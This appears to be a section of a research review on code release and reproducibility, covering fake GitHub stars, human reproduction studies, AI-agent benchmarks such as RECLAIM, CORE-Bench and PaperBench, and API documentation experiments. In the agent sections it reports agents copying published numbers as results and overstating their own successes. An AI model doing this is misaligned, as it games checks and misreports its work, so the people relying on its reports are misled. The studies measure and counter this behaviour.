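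GitHub had already deleted 90% of these repositories, and their names suggest that most were malware posing as pirated software or game cheats. But in the team's sample of surviving repositories, AI was the largest category after spam, and many of the AI repositories belonged to academic papers or startups. The sample implies that fewer than 300 AI repositories survived in total, which is far too few to produce the correlations described above but enough to make any single repository's star count unreliable. The problem also grew sharply in 2024, after Fan and colleagues and Papers with Code had collected their data. The *GitScholar* test papers date from during or after this surge, and Guandalino and colleagues warn that fake engagement could distort their measure.

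Fake stars offer a rough test of whether a high star count attracts attention by itself. Visitors can't easily tell bought stars from genuine ones, so if the number alone drew people in, both kinds should attract about as many new stars. A study by He and colleagues tracked repositories with suspected fake-star campaigns month by month. A 1% increase in genuine stars was associated with 0.36% more genuine stars the next month, compared with only 0.07% more for a 1% increase in fake stars. After two months, the association with fake stars turned slightly negative.

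A popular repository therefore seems to gain most of its momentum from whatever attracted its first real users, such as the method or the quality of the code, and little from its star count. The test is imperfect because owners who buy stars may also neglect their projects in other ways, which would make fake stars look less effective than they are. The team also found 738 software packages linked to repositories with suspected fake-star campaigns. Their median star count was 380, but about 70% of them had no other public package that depended on them.

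## Attempts by people to reproduce published papers

Citations and stars measure interest in a paper, but not whether readers can get its method to work. Several teams have tested this by choosing a set of papers and trying to reproduce their results. Their findings are relevant to two terms in the engineer's decision: p, the chance that a method works, and R, the work of rebuilding whatever the authors did not release.

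Reported success rates range from about a third to almost nine in ten, largely because the teams worked in different ways. Writing a new program from a paper's text tests whether the text is complete, while running the authors' program mostly tests the program. People also get further if they are experts rather than students, or if they have no deadline rather than a week. Teams define success differently too. Some only require the code to compile, while others require most of a paper's claims to hold.

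### Rebuilding methods from the text

The largest study, *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019), reports one person's attempts to reproduce 255 papers. Raff first tried to implement their methods between 2012 and 2017, mostly for his machine learning library, JSAT. He wrote the code himself, apart from standard libraries, and excluded any paper whose official code he had seen before succeeding. He counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. He allowed for some differences, such as a 300-fold speedup where a paper claimed 700-fold. He reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%.

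Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper or attempt, and ten of them had a statistically significant association with whether the attempt succeeded. The table shows four of these. Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as how fast the model learns.

| Feature | Value | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Readings needed | One | 45 of 45 (100%) |
| | Two or three | 70 of 78 (90%) |
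| | Four or five | 33 of 57 (58%) |
| | Six or more | 14 of 75 (19%) |
| Pseudocode | Nearly as detailed as code | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| | None | 58 of 79 (73%) |
| | Mostly complete outline | 67 of 102 (66%) |
| | Terse list of steps | 23 of 57 (40%) |
| Hyperparameters | Stated | 138 of 192 (72%) |
| | Not stated | 21 of 55 (38%) |
| Emphasis | Experiments | 66 of 80 (83%) |
| | Both | 65 of 91 (71%) |
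| | Theory | 31 of 84 (37%) |

The strongest predictor of successful reproduction is readability, which Raff measured by counting how many times he had to read a paper before he thought he had implemented the whole method. This measure is partly circular, because a method that is difficult to implement would score badly even if the paper were well written.

Papers with no pseudocode were reproduced more often than papers with a terse list of steps. Raff's explanation is that authors who leave out pseudocode describe the method clearly in some other way, while readers of a list of steps have to keep referring back to other parts of the paper.

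Raff emailed questions about 50 papers to their authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied (85%) and 1 of the 24 whose authors did not. Across all 50, he succeeded with 46%, compared with 68% of the papers he didn't ask about, presumably because he wrote to authors when he was stuck. The overall rate of 63.5% is therefore the wrong baseline for the 85%, which Hicsonmez and colleagues describe as an increase in reproducibility due to help from authors. Answers from authors probably do help a lot with difficult papers, but authors who reply may also write clearer papers, and Raff suggests that a reply may have motivated him to keep trying.

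Raff reproduced 68% of the papers with official code and 59% of the others, a gap that could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Since he never used the code, this comparison tests whether authors who release code also write more complete papers. The result gives little support to the idea that papers with code are cited more because they are better papers, although the sample is too small to rule out a true gap of 20 percentage points. Raff could not reproduce 93 papers, but 44 of them had official code that someone who only wanted to use the method could have tried.

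These results come from one person and depend on what he knew. He reproduced 27 of 28 deep learning papers but none of the 10 on Bayesian methods or fairness. He also failed to reproduce any of the 10 papers that needed a computing cluster, even though he had access to one.

### How long rebuilding takes

Raff (2020), in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, worked out how long 90 of the successful attempts took, using his reference manager for the start dates and the version history of JSAT for the end dates. The median was 53.5 days and the mean 218.8, because a minority of papers took months or years. These are calendar days, and Raff was also doing other things, so they overstate R, the working time, but they show how uncertain R is for somebody starting from the text alone.

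Counting papers as reproduced or not ignores the difference between a week and three years. Raff therefore used a survival model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Here the event is a successful reproduction:

λ(t | x) = λ₀(t) × exp(β · x)

λ is the rate at which unfinished attempts succeed at time t, λ₀ is a baseline rate, x holds the paper's features and β their weights. A feature with a weight of 0.69 doubles the rate at every moment, since exp(0.69) is about 2. The model can also use the failures, by treating them as attempts that have not succeeded yet. Raff didn't know how long he had spent on them, so he assumed 218.8 days each. Assuming 53.5 days led to the same general conclusions.

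The top readability score multiplied the rate of successful reproduction by 4.46, and the lowest multiplied it by 0.27. Raff interprets the 4.46 as a 4.46-fold reduction in reproduction time, which is exact only if the baseline rate stays constant. Having no pseudocode multiplied the rate by 1.97, and having a terse list of steps multiplied it by 0.52.

The multiplier for official code was 1.52, but the standard error implies a range from about 0.8 to 2.8. Official code was also associated with faster reproduction in a more flexible version of the model, which is odd because Raff had not looked at the code. He suspects that he put in more effort when the existence of code made him confident that the result was real.

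Raff's attempts took eight years, and he calculates that repeating the study with 125 participants would take them a combined thousand years. Tests with AI agents avoid most of that human work.

### Attempts with and without the authors' code

Raff never used the original code, so his results cannot show how much it helps. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) used the original code wherever they could find it. They took the ten most cited empirical AI papers from each of 2012, 2014 and 2016, and dropped eight of the 30 because they could not get the data or hardware. Of the remaining 22, seven had public code and data, and 15 had public data but no public code.

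The team spent at most 40 hours on each paper and did not contact the authors. It counted each pairing of a method with a dataset as one experiment. An experiment succeeded if its numbers were identical to the paper's or led to the same conclusion. A paper was a success if every experiment the team completed succeeded, and a partial success if only some did.

| Public material | Success | Partial success | Failure | No experiment completed | Reproduced at least partly |
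|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 of 7 (86%) |
| Data only | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 of 15 (33%) |

The paper's list of individual results does not match these totals. It labels two of the seven papers with code as failures, which would make the first rate 5 of 7. But for one of the two, a 2014 paper on classifying satellite-style images with many color bands, the list also shows that the team completed 6 of 16 experiments and all six succeeded. The study's rule counts this as a success, so 6 of 7 appears to be correct.

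Success is a lenient label here because it is based only on the experiments that the team completed. Among the five successes with code, the share of experiments completed ranged from 10% to 86%. In the 10% case, the team completed one experiment out of ten, and its result matched the paper's.

With so few papers, the rates are also very uncertain. The 95% Wilson intervals, which suit small samples, are 49% to 97% for papers with code and data and 15% to 58% for papers with data only. These intervals overlap, which does not rule out a real difference. Fisher's exact test, which compares the two groups directly, gives p = 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. If the disputed paper is counted as a failure, p is 0.17.

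Counting experiments instead of papers reverses the result. For papers with code, 20 of the 45 completed experiments succeeded (44%), and for papers with only data, 41 of 74 did (55%). The reversal is due to one paper with code that accounts for 24 failed experiments and one without code that accounts for 34 successful ones. Without those two papers, 20 of 21 experiments succeeded for papers with code and 7 of 28 for papers with only data. Counting papers is more sensible because experiments from the same paper tend to succeed or fail together, but the reversal shows how much the results depend on a few papers.

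The time limit also affected the comparison, because the team ran out of time on seven of the ten data-only papers it failed to reproduce. Raff had no deadline and no code, and reproduced almost twice as large a share of his papers, though under different rules and often on familiar topics. So part of the benefit of code is speed. This is still an advantage for uptake, because engineers choosing a method have deadlines too.

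Gundersen and colleagues conclude that the quality of data documentation matters for reproduction, but the quality of code documentation does not. The evidence on data is fairly consistent, as the team could not reproduce any of the five papers whose dataset differed from the version online, or any of the four that did not explain how the data was split into training and test sets.

The conclusion about code is much weaker. Only one of the seven papers with code failed, which is too few failures to link to particular flaws in the code. The team recorded poorly documented code only once. The most common flaw was releasing code for the method without the scripts for the experiments. It affected five papers, and the team reproduced four of them at least partly. This suggests that incomplete code is better than none for researchers with 40 hours to spare, but there is little evidence here about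 whether documentation helps people with less time.

### The estimate for 2024 papers

Coakley and colleagues used these rates to estimate the reproducibility of the whole field. In 2024, 64% of the empirical papers at their five conferences had open code and open data, and 27% had only open data. Multiplying each share by the matching rate gives

0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%

The same calculation gives 28% for 2014. Papers with private data add nothing to either total.

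The team tested none of these papers, so the estimate is subject to the uncertainty in the results for the 22 papers that Gundersen and colleagues tried to reproduce. The estimate is 35% using the lower ends of both Wilson intervals and 78% using the upper ends. Counting the disputed 2014 paper as a failure would lower the estimate for more than 11,000 papers from 64% to 55%.

The rise since 2014 depends on the same assumption. If code made no difference and every paper with open data had the pooled success rate of 50%, the estimate would rise only from 34% to about 46%, entirely because more papers use open data. Coakley and colleagues call their estimate highly uncertain, but say they found no better data to base it on.

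The estimate is probably also too high. Gundersen and colleagues had the code, whereas Coakley and colleagues counted any paper that mentioned a link to code. Very highly cited papers may also be easier to reproduce than ordinary ones. The 64% includes partial successes, so it is the share of papers from which a small team could reproduce at least one experiment in a week.

### Whether released code runs

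In *Repeatability in Computer Systems Research*, Collberg and Proebsting (2016) tested only whether outsiders could get a paper's code and build it into a working program. They examined 601 papers, mostly from 2012, on subjects such as databases, security and programming languages, and excluded those that did not depend on code or that needed special hardware. Their student assistants searched for the code, emailed authors who had not published it, and tried to build whatever they obtained.

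For 32.3% of the remaining papers, an assistant obtained the code and built it within 30 minutes. The figure rose to 48.3% with no time limit, and to 54.0% when the team also counted systems whose authors said the code would build. Papers whose code the team never obtained count as failures, so these rates understate how often released code builds. Coakley and colleagues cite the 48.3% as the share of 601 code-sharing papers whose code would execute, but the 601 include papers without code. The team did not check any results.

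Whether a system's code builds also depends on who tries to build it. Brown University's *Examining “Reproducibility in Computer Science”* lists the results of volunteers who rechecked some early findings from Collberg's group. The group had recorded 115 systems that built and 113 that did not. The volunteers built 34 of the 113 and confirmed two failures, which raises the share that builds from about half to about two thirds. They did not recheck the other 77, and they may have picked systems they thought would build.

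In computer graphics, Bonneel and colleagues tried to run the software for the 151 SIGGRAPH papers that had any. The four testers, all experienced graphics researchers, could not get 19 packages to compile or run and lacked the hardware for five more, so about 84% ran. But they had to change the source code of 68 packages, and 27 took more than 100 minutes to get working.

Many of the problems had simple causes. Authors had not said which versions of other software their code needed, and newer versions no longer worked with it. Some gave no example commands or input data, and some did not describe the settings or the output format. Each of these gaps makes more work for an engineer trying to learn and integrate the method, and a less experienced engineer might have given up on many of the packages that the testers repaired.

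### Rerunning code and testing a claim

A paper can be wrong even if its code reproduces the published numbers. If researchers accidentally trained their model on the test data, for example, anyone who reruns their code will get the same inflated score. Hicsonmez and colleagues list this error among those that readers cannot see in a paper. Someone who rebuilds the method from the text would probably get a lower score and look for the reason.

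Raff and Farris (2022), in *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility*, argue that releasing code can delay the discovery of problems in a paper. Their main example is word2vec, a widely used method from 2013 for representing words as lists of numbers. Researchers studied and reused it through the original code or direct translations of that code. It took six years for anyone to publicly document that the code and the paper describe different procedures, and Raff and Farris know of no independent reproduction. They argue that without the code, other researchers would have failed to reproduce the results, and word2vec's authors would have had to correct the paper.

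However, nobody could have found that mismatch without the code. Raff and Farris say that people, including a co-author, have also failed to reproduce paragraph2vec, a 2014 follow-up that shares an author with word2vec. They suggest that the release of word2vec's code may be partly to blame. But Gundersen and colleagues found no usable official code for paragraph2vec, and could not complete any of its three experiments in 40 hours. Withholding code evidently didn't force a correction in that case, perhaps because authors often don't reply to emails. About half of those Raff contacted never answered.

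Raff and Farris object to treating code as proof. A reviewer who has seen the program run may not check whether it does what the paper describes, and authors may leave important details out of the text because the code contains them. Raff and Farris accept that sharing code probably speeds up the adoption of methods that work, and they do not claim that withholding it is usually better.

An attempt to rebuild a method may fail because of the rebuilder's own mistakes. Even a successful attempt may not support the paper's main claim, which is often that the new method beats older ones. Raff cites Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), who tried to reproduce 18 papers on recommending products or films with neural networks. They reproduced seven with reasonable effort, but six of those seven methods performed worse than an older method that they had tuned properly.

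An engineer can run official code on the company's own data and see whether it helps, without settling any of these questions. If the paper's explanation is wrong, the program may still be useful, as word2vec was. The recommendation papers are riskier, because the new method would have run and given reasonable results. Only a comparison with a well-tuned older method would have shown that switching was not worthwhile.

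## Attempts by AI agents to rebuild papers with and without the authors' code

Raff often needed weeks or months to rebuild a method from its paper. An AI agent, meaning a language model that edits files and runs commands until it marks the task as finished, can make an attempt within a day or so for tens of dollars or less. If agents reliably succeeded, R, the work of rebuilding, would hardly affect the engineer's decision, and a paper-only release would be almost as useful as one with code. Several teams have tested how close agents are to that reliability.

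### Success rates by what the authors released

RECLAIM is the set of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers that Salunkhe and colleagues sorted into Run, Retrain and Reimplement groups. For each paper, the team chose in advance the experiment that needed the least compute while still supporting the main claim, and set that experiment and its result as the target. For SharpZO, the target is 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images. The agent received the paper, links to whatever the authors had released, and the target, but not the settings that produced it. It had to install the software, fix errors, decide how to use a fixed number of GPU hours, then run the experiment itself and get the same number within a stated tolerance.

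A separate model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, graded each run from its logs and saved files, and gave zero to any agent that copied the number from the paper. Three people graded the same runs without seeing the model's grades, and mostly agreed with them (an F1 score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). The agents' own reports were much less reliable. MiniMax-M2.7 reported 43 successes, of which the grader confirmed at most 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported 19 and the grader counted 27.

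The best agent in each group reproduced 41% of the Run papers, 27% of the Retrain papers and 15% of the Reimplement papers. Across all four agents, 22% of attempts succeeded when the authors had released code (60 of 268) and 10% when they had not (13 of 132).

The benefit of weights is less clear. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the strongest agent overall, fell from 41% on Run papers to 27% without weights, which could easily be chance (z = 1.2), whereas its fall to 12% on Reimplement papers is unlikely to be chance (z = 2.7). Three of the four agents had higher average grades on Retrain papers than on Run papers. One reason may be that agents evaluated the wrong released file in 18 of 136 Run attempts, compared with 9 of 132 Retrain attempts. For seven papers, the released model card or configuration file also gave a different setting from the paper. Clearer labels on the files might have prevented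 some of these failures.

Salunkhe and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and name the main outcome of each attempt.

| Main outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran the right experiment, but the result was outside the tolerance | 76 |
| Reproduced the target | 72 |
| Rebuilt the method without checking it against the paper's numbers | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 46 |
| Evaluated the wrong file | 38 |
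| Failed before producing any number | 31 |
| Could not install the software | 24 |
| Never started an experiment | 13 |
| Copied a number that came with the release | 9 |
| No label | 28 |

The count of 72 is one lower than the grader's total of 73 because one successful run received a different label.

Lack of computing time explains few of the failures. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of the GPU hours they were allowed. On the 12 papers that needed the most computing time, the agents used only 6.2% of their hours and succeeded once in 48 attempts. In many runs, the agent stopped too early, often with a program it had never compared with anything in the paper. Of the 63 attempts that ended this way, 38 were on papers without code. Agents that rebuilt a method usually checked part of it against a published number before they used much computing time.

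Of the 73 successful attempts, 60 were on papers with code, and the authors' main script ran in 58 of those 60. But the script also ran in at least three quarters of the failed attempts on papers with code, so running it was far from sufficient for success.

Authors decided for themselves what to release, which weakens the comparison between groups. Papers without code may have more complicated methods or describe them less well. The agents may also have seen some of the public code in training, which would inflate the results for papers that have it. Each agent tried each paper only once, and the team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so the absolute rates are lower than the best agents of 2026 would achieve. Nobody knows whether a person using the same hardware would have done better on the 76 near misses.

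### Papers whose code is known to work

Stronger agents do very well when the code works. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives agents the code and data of papers that people had already reproduced, drawn from several fields. At the hardest level, the agent has to get the code running and answer questions about the results. The leaderboard page *Claude Code* lists scores for several models in Anthropic's coding agent of that name, from 42% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 78% for Claude Opus 4.5. The automatic grading behind these scores contained errors. After correcting them by hand, Sayash Kapoor announced in December 2025 that *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

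In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Siegel and colleagues (2026) argue that a high score does not show whether agents take shortcuts, how reliable they are or how they would cope with different papers. The choice of papers probably explains part of the gap between CORE-Bench scores and the 41% in RECLAIM, since RECLAIM includes whatever authors released, whether or not it works. RECLAIM also used computers with an uncommon type of processor, for which some standard packages had no ready-made version. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got around this on one paper by building the missing package from source.

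Agents also do worse on less tidy code. *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on software from AI security papers. Human experts had been able to run the software, but the agent set up only 28% of the packages.

A good agent can now fix many of the kinds of fault that Bonneel's team repaired by hand in graphics software, such as missing version numbers. Agents therefore make rough code more useful than it was when people had to run it themselves.

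### Papers without code

In OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025), agents have to rebuild 20 papers from ICML 2024 from scratch. The papers' authors helped write the grading scheme, which has 8,316 items. The full test checks whether the code implements the method, runs and produces the right results. A cheaper version, called Code-Dev, grades the code without running it. Agents' apparent ability differs greatly between the two versions.

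| Version | Agent or model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Code-Dev | Qwen3.8-Max | 93.0% |
| Code-Dev | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.5% |
| Code-Dev | Claude Fable 5 | 88.8% |
| Full | AiScientist with GLM-5 | 33.7% |
| Full | CLEAR | 29.9% |
| Full | Codex with GPT-5.5 | 29.5% |

The Code-Dev scores came from Alibaba's Qwen team in August 2026. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the full test on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and on their own system, AiScientist. The CLEAR score is from November 2026, when *CLEAR* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reported a cost of $7.91 per paper.

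The best agent in 2025 scored 21% on the full test, so progress there has been slower than on code alone, where agents have scored above 90%. Part of the gap between the versions is due to the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than GPT-5.5 and would presumably do better on the full test. But a model can also write code that looks right to a grader and still fails to run or gives the wrong results. A score of 100% is also a lot to expect, since leading machine learning PhDs scored 41% in 48 hours, according to Chen and colleagues. Scores also differ widely between papers, with Codex scoring 57% on one and 1.5% on another.

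*Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (Hans and Bilionis, 2026) reports a much higher success rate. Hans and Bilionis ran agents twelve times on four papers about learning physical fields or equations from data, and barred them from using the authors' code. The agents matched all 158 targets. Agents given only a prompt had often stopped partway or counted copied figures as results, so Hans and Bilionis made the agents record each target in a file. A separate program blocked the agents from finishing until every target had a logged run and a comparison with the paper.

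This suggests that better tools can prevent much of the early stopping in RECLAIM. But the agents chose their own targets and their own rules for what counted as a match, so the 158 successes are not comparable with RECLAIM's 15%. The papers were also favorable cases. Three date from 2016 or 2017, so the models could have learned from other people's implementations, and Bilionis is an author of the fourth.

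### What the text leaves out

The reasons agents fail without code are easier to study in social science, where analyses take little computing power and results are easy to compare. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 economics and political science papers that other researchers had already reproduced. The agents received the original data and a description of the methods, with all the results removed. The best agent got the sign right for 91% of the coefficients it produced, while always guessing "positive" would have been right for 68%. More than 80% of its coefficients differed from the original values by no more than 1.96 of the original standard errors. Exact agreement across a whole paper was much rarer, and at most about a fifth of papers earned the top average grade.

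The largest share of the discrepancies arose because the papers' text was incomplete or contradicted the authors' code. One paper, for example, did not mention that its dataset used the number 200 for Democrats, so the agents had to guess. One guessed 100, and another guessed 200 and got closer to the published results. The code would have shown them the correct number. The team used a language model to trace the errors, and human reviewers confirmed only 33 of the 49 causes they checked, so the exact shares are uncertain.

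The study also shows that a single run can be misleading. When two of the agents repeated their attempts at 20 of the papers, 25% to 32% of the compared coefficients differed by more than 1.96 standard errors between runs.

### The same papers with and without code

A preregistered draft from 2026, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Computational Reproducibility Checks*, avoids RECLAIM's main weakness by giving agents the same papers with and without code. It covers 16 articles from *Psychological Science*, divided into 35 tasks. Agents had the manuscript and the data in both conditions. A target, which was a group of published values, counted as reproduced only if every value matched.

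| Agent | Targets reproduced with code | Without code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70% | 41% |

Differences between papers cannot explain this gap of about 30 percentage points, so it is the best evidence so far that code still helps strong agents. Code also reduced Claude's median time per task from 17.7 to 7.2 minutes, though it saved GPT-5.5 no time. Each agent made one attempt per task in each condition. The scores also depend somewhat on how strictly one defines a match, and GPT-5.5's score with code falls to 57% with exact tolerances.

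The gap may be larger than for ordinary releases, because the journal had already checked that these papers' results could be reproduced. Rerunning a statistical analysis is also simpler than training a model, so the gap may not be the same size in machine learning.

### Whether agents make code release unnecessary

One view is that authors waste their time packaging code, because an agent can easily rewrite the method in whatever framework the user prefers, without the original's outdated dependencies or bugs. The idea that a paper should be enough on its own is older than agents. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* describes Chris Drummond's argument that rerunning an author's code is desirable but not sufficient for good science. The article adds that a paper may have failed to capture its own contribution if nobody can reproduce it without the code.

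In the earlier invented example, an agent that cut the engineer's rebuilding time from 10 days to 1 would cut the total work from 15 days to 6. That is less than the expected benefit of 8 days, so the method would be worth trying from the paper alone, though official code would still be the better option. If the engineer needed 3 more days to check whether the agent's program was correct, the total would rise to 9 days and the method would again not be worth trying.

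The opposite view is that reference code becomes more valuable as agents write more of the programs, because it makes their work easier to check. With a reference implementation, an agent can run its own program and the reference on the same input and find the step at which they diverge. With only the paper, it can compare its final result with a published number, but a mismatch doesn't show what went wrong. Salunkhe and colleagues describe a test called MirrorCode, in which agents rebuild whole programs without seeing the code but can run the original as often as they like to check their work at every step.

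For ICML 2026, Hugging Face organized a public challenge in which 1,221 people used coding agents to test claims from 2,226 papers. Hugging Face's instructions for the agents, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, required an attempt even when a paper had no code. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* (2026), reports that 266 papers (about 12%) were fully reproducible. But the checks were weak, and different teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. Some apparent refutations also turned out to be wrong. Missing code or data was one of the main reasons for inconclusive results.

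The evidence favors continuing to release code, but it gives authors less reason to polish it. Agents are already good at installing and repairing code that basically works, which is much of what packaging does for a user. They are worse at recovering details that exist only in the code. Known outputs for a few inputs would help agents check their work, but authors release this kind of evidence less often than code. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Autonomous Research Agents* that, in a sample of 24 systems for automating research, 83% had released code but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run.

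In RECLAIM, the strongest agent gained more from code than the weaker agents did. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reproduced 34% of papers with code and 12% without, while the three weaker agents together reproduced 18% and 9%. Better agents may eventually close the gap between papers with and without code as their success rates approach 100%, since an agent that can rebuild almost any paper has little to gain from code.

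### An experiment that could settle the argument

The psychology study's design would work for machine learning too. Researchers could take papers with working code, published after the agents' training data ends, and have the strongest agents try to rebuild each one several times. The agents would have the code in one condition and only the text and data in another. In a third, they could run the code on inputs of their choice but not read it. AutoExperiment (Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a step in this direction, but it removes at most five functions from the code of only four papers.

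If agents did equally well with the paper alone, with a program they could run, and with code they could read, this would show that code release no longer matters much for reproduction. If they did worse with the paper alone but caught up once they could run the program, the code would be useful mainly for checking their work. If they needed to read the code, it would be useful for supplying details missing from the paper. Researchers should also test each rebuilt method on a new dataset, because engineers need it to work on their company's data and have little use for the published number.

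That experiment would measure reproduction, not uptake. If agents replace code release, the citation advantage of papers with code should also shrink among papers published from now on. Such a decline would be weaker evidence than the experiment, because the kinds of authors who withhold code may be changing at the same time.

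## Experiments and field studies on documentation and API design

After getting a method's code to run, an engineer still has to work out which functions to call, what data to give them and whether the output is right. In the model of the decision to try a method, this is the work of learning the method (L). Software engineering researchers have studied this work for decades, mostly with ordinary software libraries. They usually study the API (application programming interface), the set of functions and conventions through which a programmer calls a piece of software.

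Some of these studies are controlled experiments in which the researchers decide who gets the better documentation, so a famous author or an unusually good method can't explain the results, as either can for differences in citations or GitHub stars. But the experiments last a few hours at most, and they measure whether people complete a task, not whether they go on using the software.

### What programmers say stops them

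Robillard (2009), in *What Makes APIs Hard to Learn?*, asked Microsoft developers about the last public API they had learned. He invited 1,000 people and 80 answered, each naming up to three obstacles in their own words. Learning resources, such as documentation and code examples, came up in 50 of the 80 responses. API design came up in 36, the developer's background in 17, technical problems such as build tools in 15, and interruptions or lack of time in 13.

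Robillard and DeLine (2010), in *A field study of API learning obstacles*, followed this up with 28 interviews and a second survey, in which 334 other Microsoft developers rated how severe five kinds of obstacle had been. They rated missing high-level documentation (concepts, typical patterns of use and substantial examples) as the most severe. Missing details about individual functions, such as the meaning of an error code, came next, followed by the design of the API. About 41% of respondents rated the lack of high-level documentation as worse than the lack of details, and 21% said the opposite.

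The interviews help to explain this ranking. Developers could usually find out what each function did, but had trouble working out which functions to combine for their own purpose. In a machine learning library, for instance, the reference pages might describe every training function but give no guidance on which one suits a small dataset. Developers preferred short examples that showed several functions working together. Examples that called a single function were little help, and long examples were easy to copy but hard to understand.

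The developers also wanted to know what the designers had and hadn't intended the API for. One software architect described a lot of debugging to find apparently serious memory leaks that turned out to be the API's normal behavior. When the documentation didn't explain such things, developers read the source code or ran small experiments. Most had access to the API's source code, the team that wrote it, or both. Users of research code can usually read the source too, but many authors don't answer emails.

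Uddin and Robillard (2015), in *How API Documentation Fails*, collected examples of bad documentation from 69 IBM staff and sorted them into ten types of problem. Another 254 IBM developers and architects then rated the problems. Their top priorities for fixing were incomplete, ambiguous and incorrect documentation. Incorrect documentation was rare but did serious damage. Problems of presentation, such as long-winded text or information scattered over many pages, mattered less to them.

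Outdated documentation can be hard to spot. In HBase, a database system, the function getServers returned a collection of servers in one version and an integer in a later one. A programmer reading the old documentation would find the correct function name but misunderstand what it returned.

This survey also asked about something close to uptake, since respondents could rate a problem as a "blocker", meaning that they could not get past it and picked another API. Six of the ten problems received this rating at least once: incomplete, ambiguous, outdated, incorrect and inconsistent documentation, and examples without enough explanation. Because a problem could make this list on one person's rating, the result shows that bad documentation can lose users but not how many.

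Asking people about their problems can miss the ones they don't remember or don't think worth mentioning. *Software Documentation Issues Unveiled* (Aghajani, Nagy and colleagues, 2019) therefore examined 878 emails, forum discussions, issue reports and proposed code changes that concerned documentation, and found 162 types of problem. *Software Documentation* (Aghajani, Nagy and colleagues, 2020) then asked 78 practitioners which problems on a shorter list were important.

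| Problem | Practitioners who called it important |
|---|---|
| Unclear text | 88% |
| No documentation for a new feature | 69% |
| No instructions for installation, deployment or release | 68% |
| Faulty tutorial | 65% |
| Inappropriate installation instructions | 63% |
| Errors in code examples | 59% |
| Documentation that disagrees with the code | 59% |
| Missing comments in the code | 28% |

The low figure for code comments suggests that authors with little time should test the installation instructions and the tutorial before they annotate every function. Several practitioners recommended having somebody outside the project do the testing, because the developers already know what the instructions leave out. But 65 of the 78 worked for one company in automation technology, and researchers who want to modify a method may need the comments more than these practitioners did.

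All these surveys record opinions, and the response rates for the Microsoft and IBM surveys were between 8% and 24%. People who had struggled with an API may have been more likely to reply. They may also have blamed the documentation for a confusing design or for gaps in their own knowledge. An experiment can avoid both problems by giving similar people different documentation for the same software.

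### Experiments on documentation

In *Optimizing API Documentation* (Meng, Steinhardt and Schubert, 2020), 22 developers and students worked on five tasks, such as arranging a return shipment, using an unfamiliar API for booking parcel deliveries. Half had documentation that closely followed the original. The others had a version the researchers had revised according to their own guidelines, with a short overview, sections organized by task, explanations beside the relevant code, and examples that worked when copied unchanged.

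Participants with the revised documentation completed 86% of the sub-tasks correctly, while participants with the original completed 74%. Because the groups were small and their scores varied, the true difference could be anywhere from about 1 to 24 percentage points. The average time per task hardly differed, at 364 seconds with the revised version and 374 with the original. Participants with the revised version spent 40 seconds less per task working outside the documentation, but they seem to have spent slightly longer reading it.

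Because the team changed many things at once, the experiment can't show which change helped. The team also knew the tasks in advance and added explanations only to sections that participants might need. An ordinary author doesn't know what readers will want to do, so the same effort would probably help less.

The two groups gave the documentation similar ratings for quality (3.9 and 3.7 out of 5) and found the tasks about equally difficult. Meng and colleagues attribute the similarity to their simple questionnaire. Another possibility is that people often don't notice mistakes that better documentation would have prevented. If so, surveys of what frustrates programmers miss some of the harm caused by poor documentation.

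Sohan and colleagues (2017) tested the effect of usage examples by giving 26 software engineers tasks with a WordPress API. According to the summary by Aghajani and colleagues, participants without examples spent longer coding, made more attempts and succeeded less often. The form of an example may also matter. In a user study for a thesis, Alharbi found that people understood linear code examples more easily and preferred them.

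*How Do API Documentation and Static Typing Affect API Usability?* (Endrikat, Hanenberg and colleagues, 2014) compared documentation with type declarations, which state in the code what kind of value a function accepts and returns, such as a customer or an address. The team asked 25 students to write a program that arranged the delivery of a kitchen, using an unfamiliar library of about 2,000 lines. Some students had text files with explanations and examples, and some did not. Within each group, some had code with type declarations and automatic type checking, and others had the same code without them.

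| Average time to finish | With documentation | Without documentation |
|---|---|---|
| With type declarations | 64 minutes | 118 minutes |
| Without type declarations | 137 minutes | 146 minutes |

Overall, students with documentation finished about 34 minutes sooner. The 95% confidence interval runs from 75 minutes sooner to 7 minutes later, so the result is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.075). Excluding the time spent reading the documentation makes the result significant (p = 0.008), but total time is the fairer measure of the work of learning, because students have to read documentation to benefit from it. The true benefit may be somewhat larger, because three students, all working without documentation, ran out of time, and the team counted each of them as taking 191 minutes.

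Type declarations had a clearer effect, saving about 53 minutes (p = 0.007). In a related experiment, Petersen, Hanenberg and Robbes (2014) found that such an advantage remains when programmers use a modern editor that suggests code. Type declarations are optional in Python, the main language of machine learning, but authors can add them with little effort. A program can then check them against the code, which it can't easily do with a written explanation.

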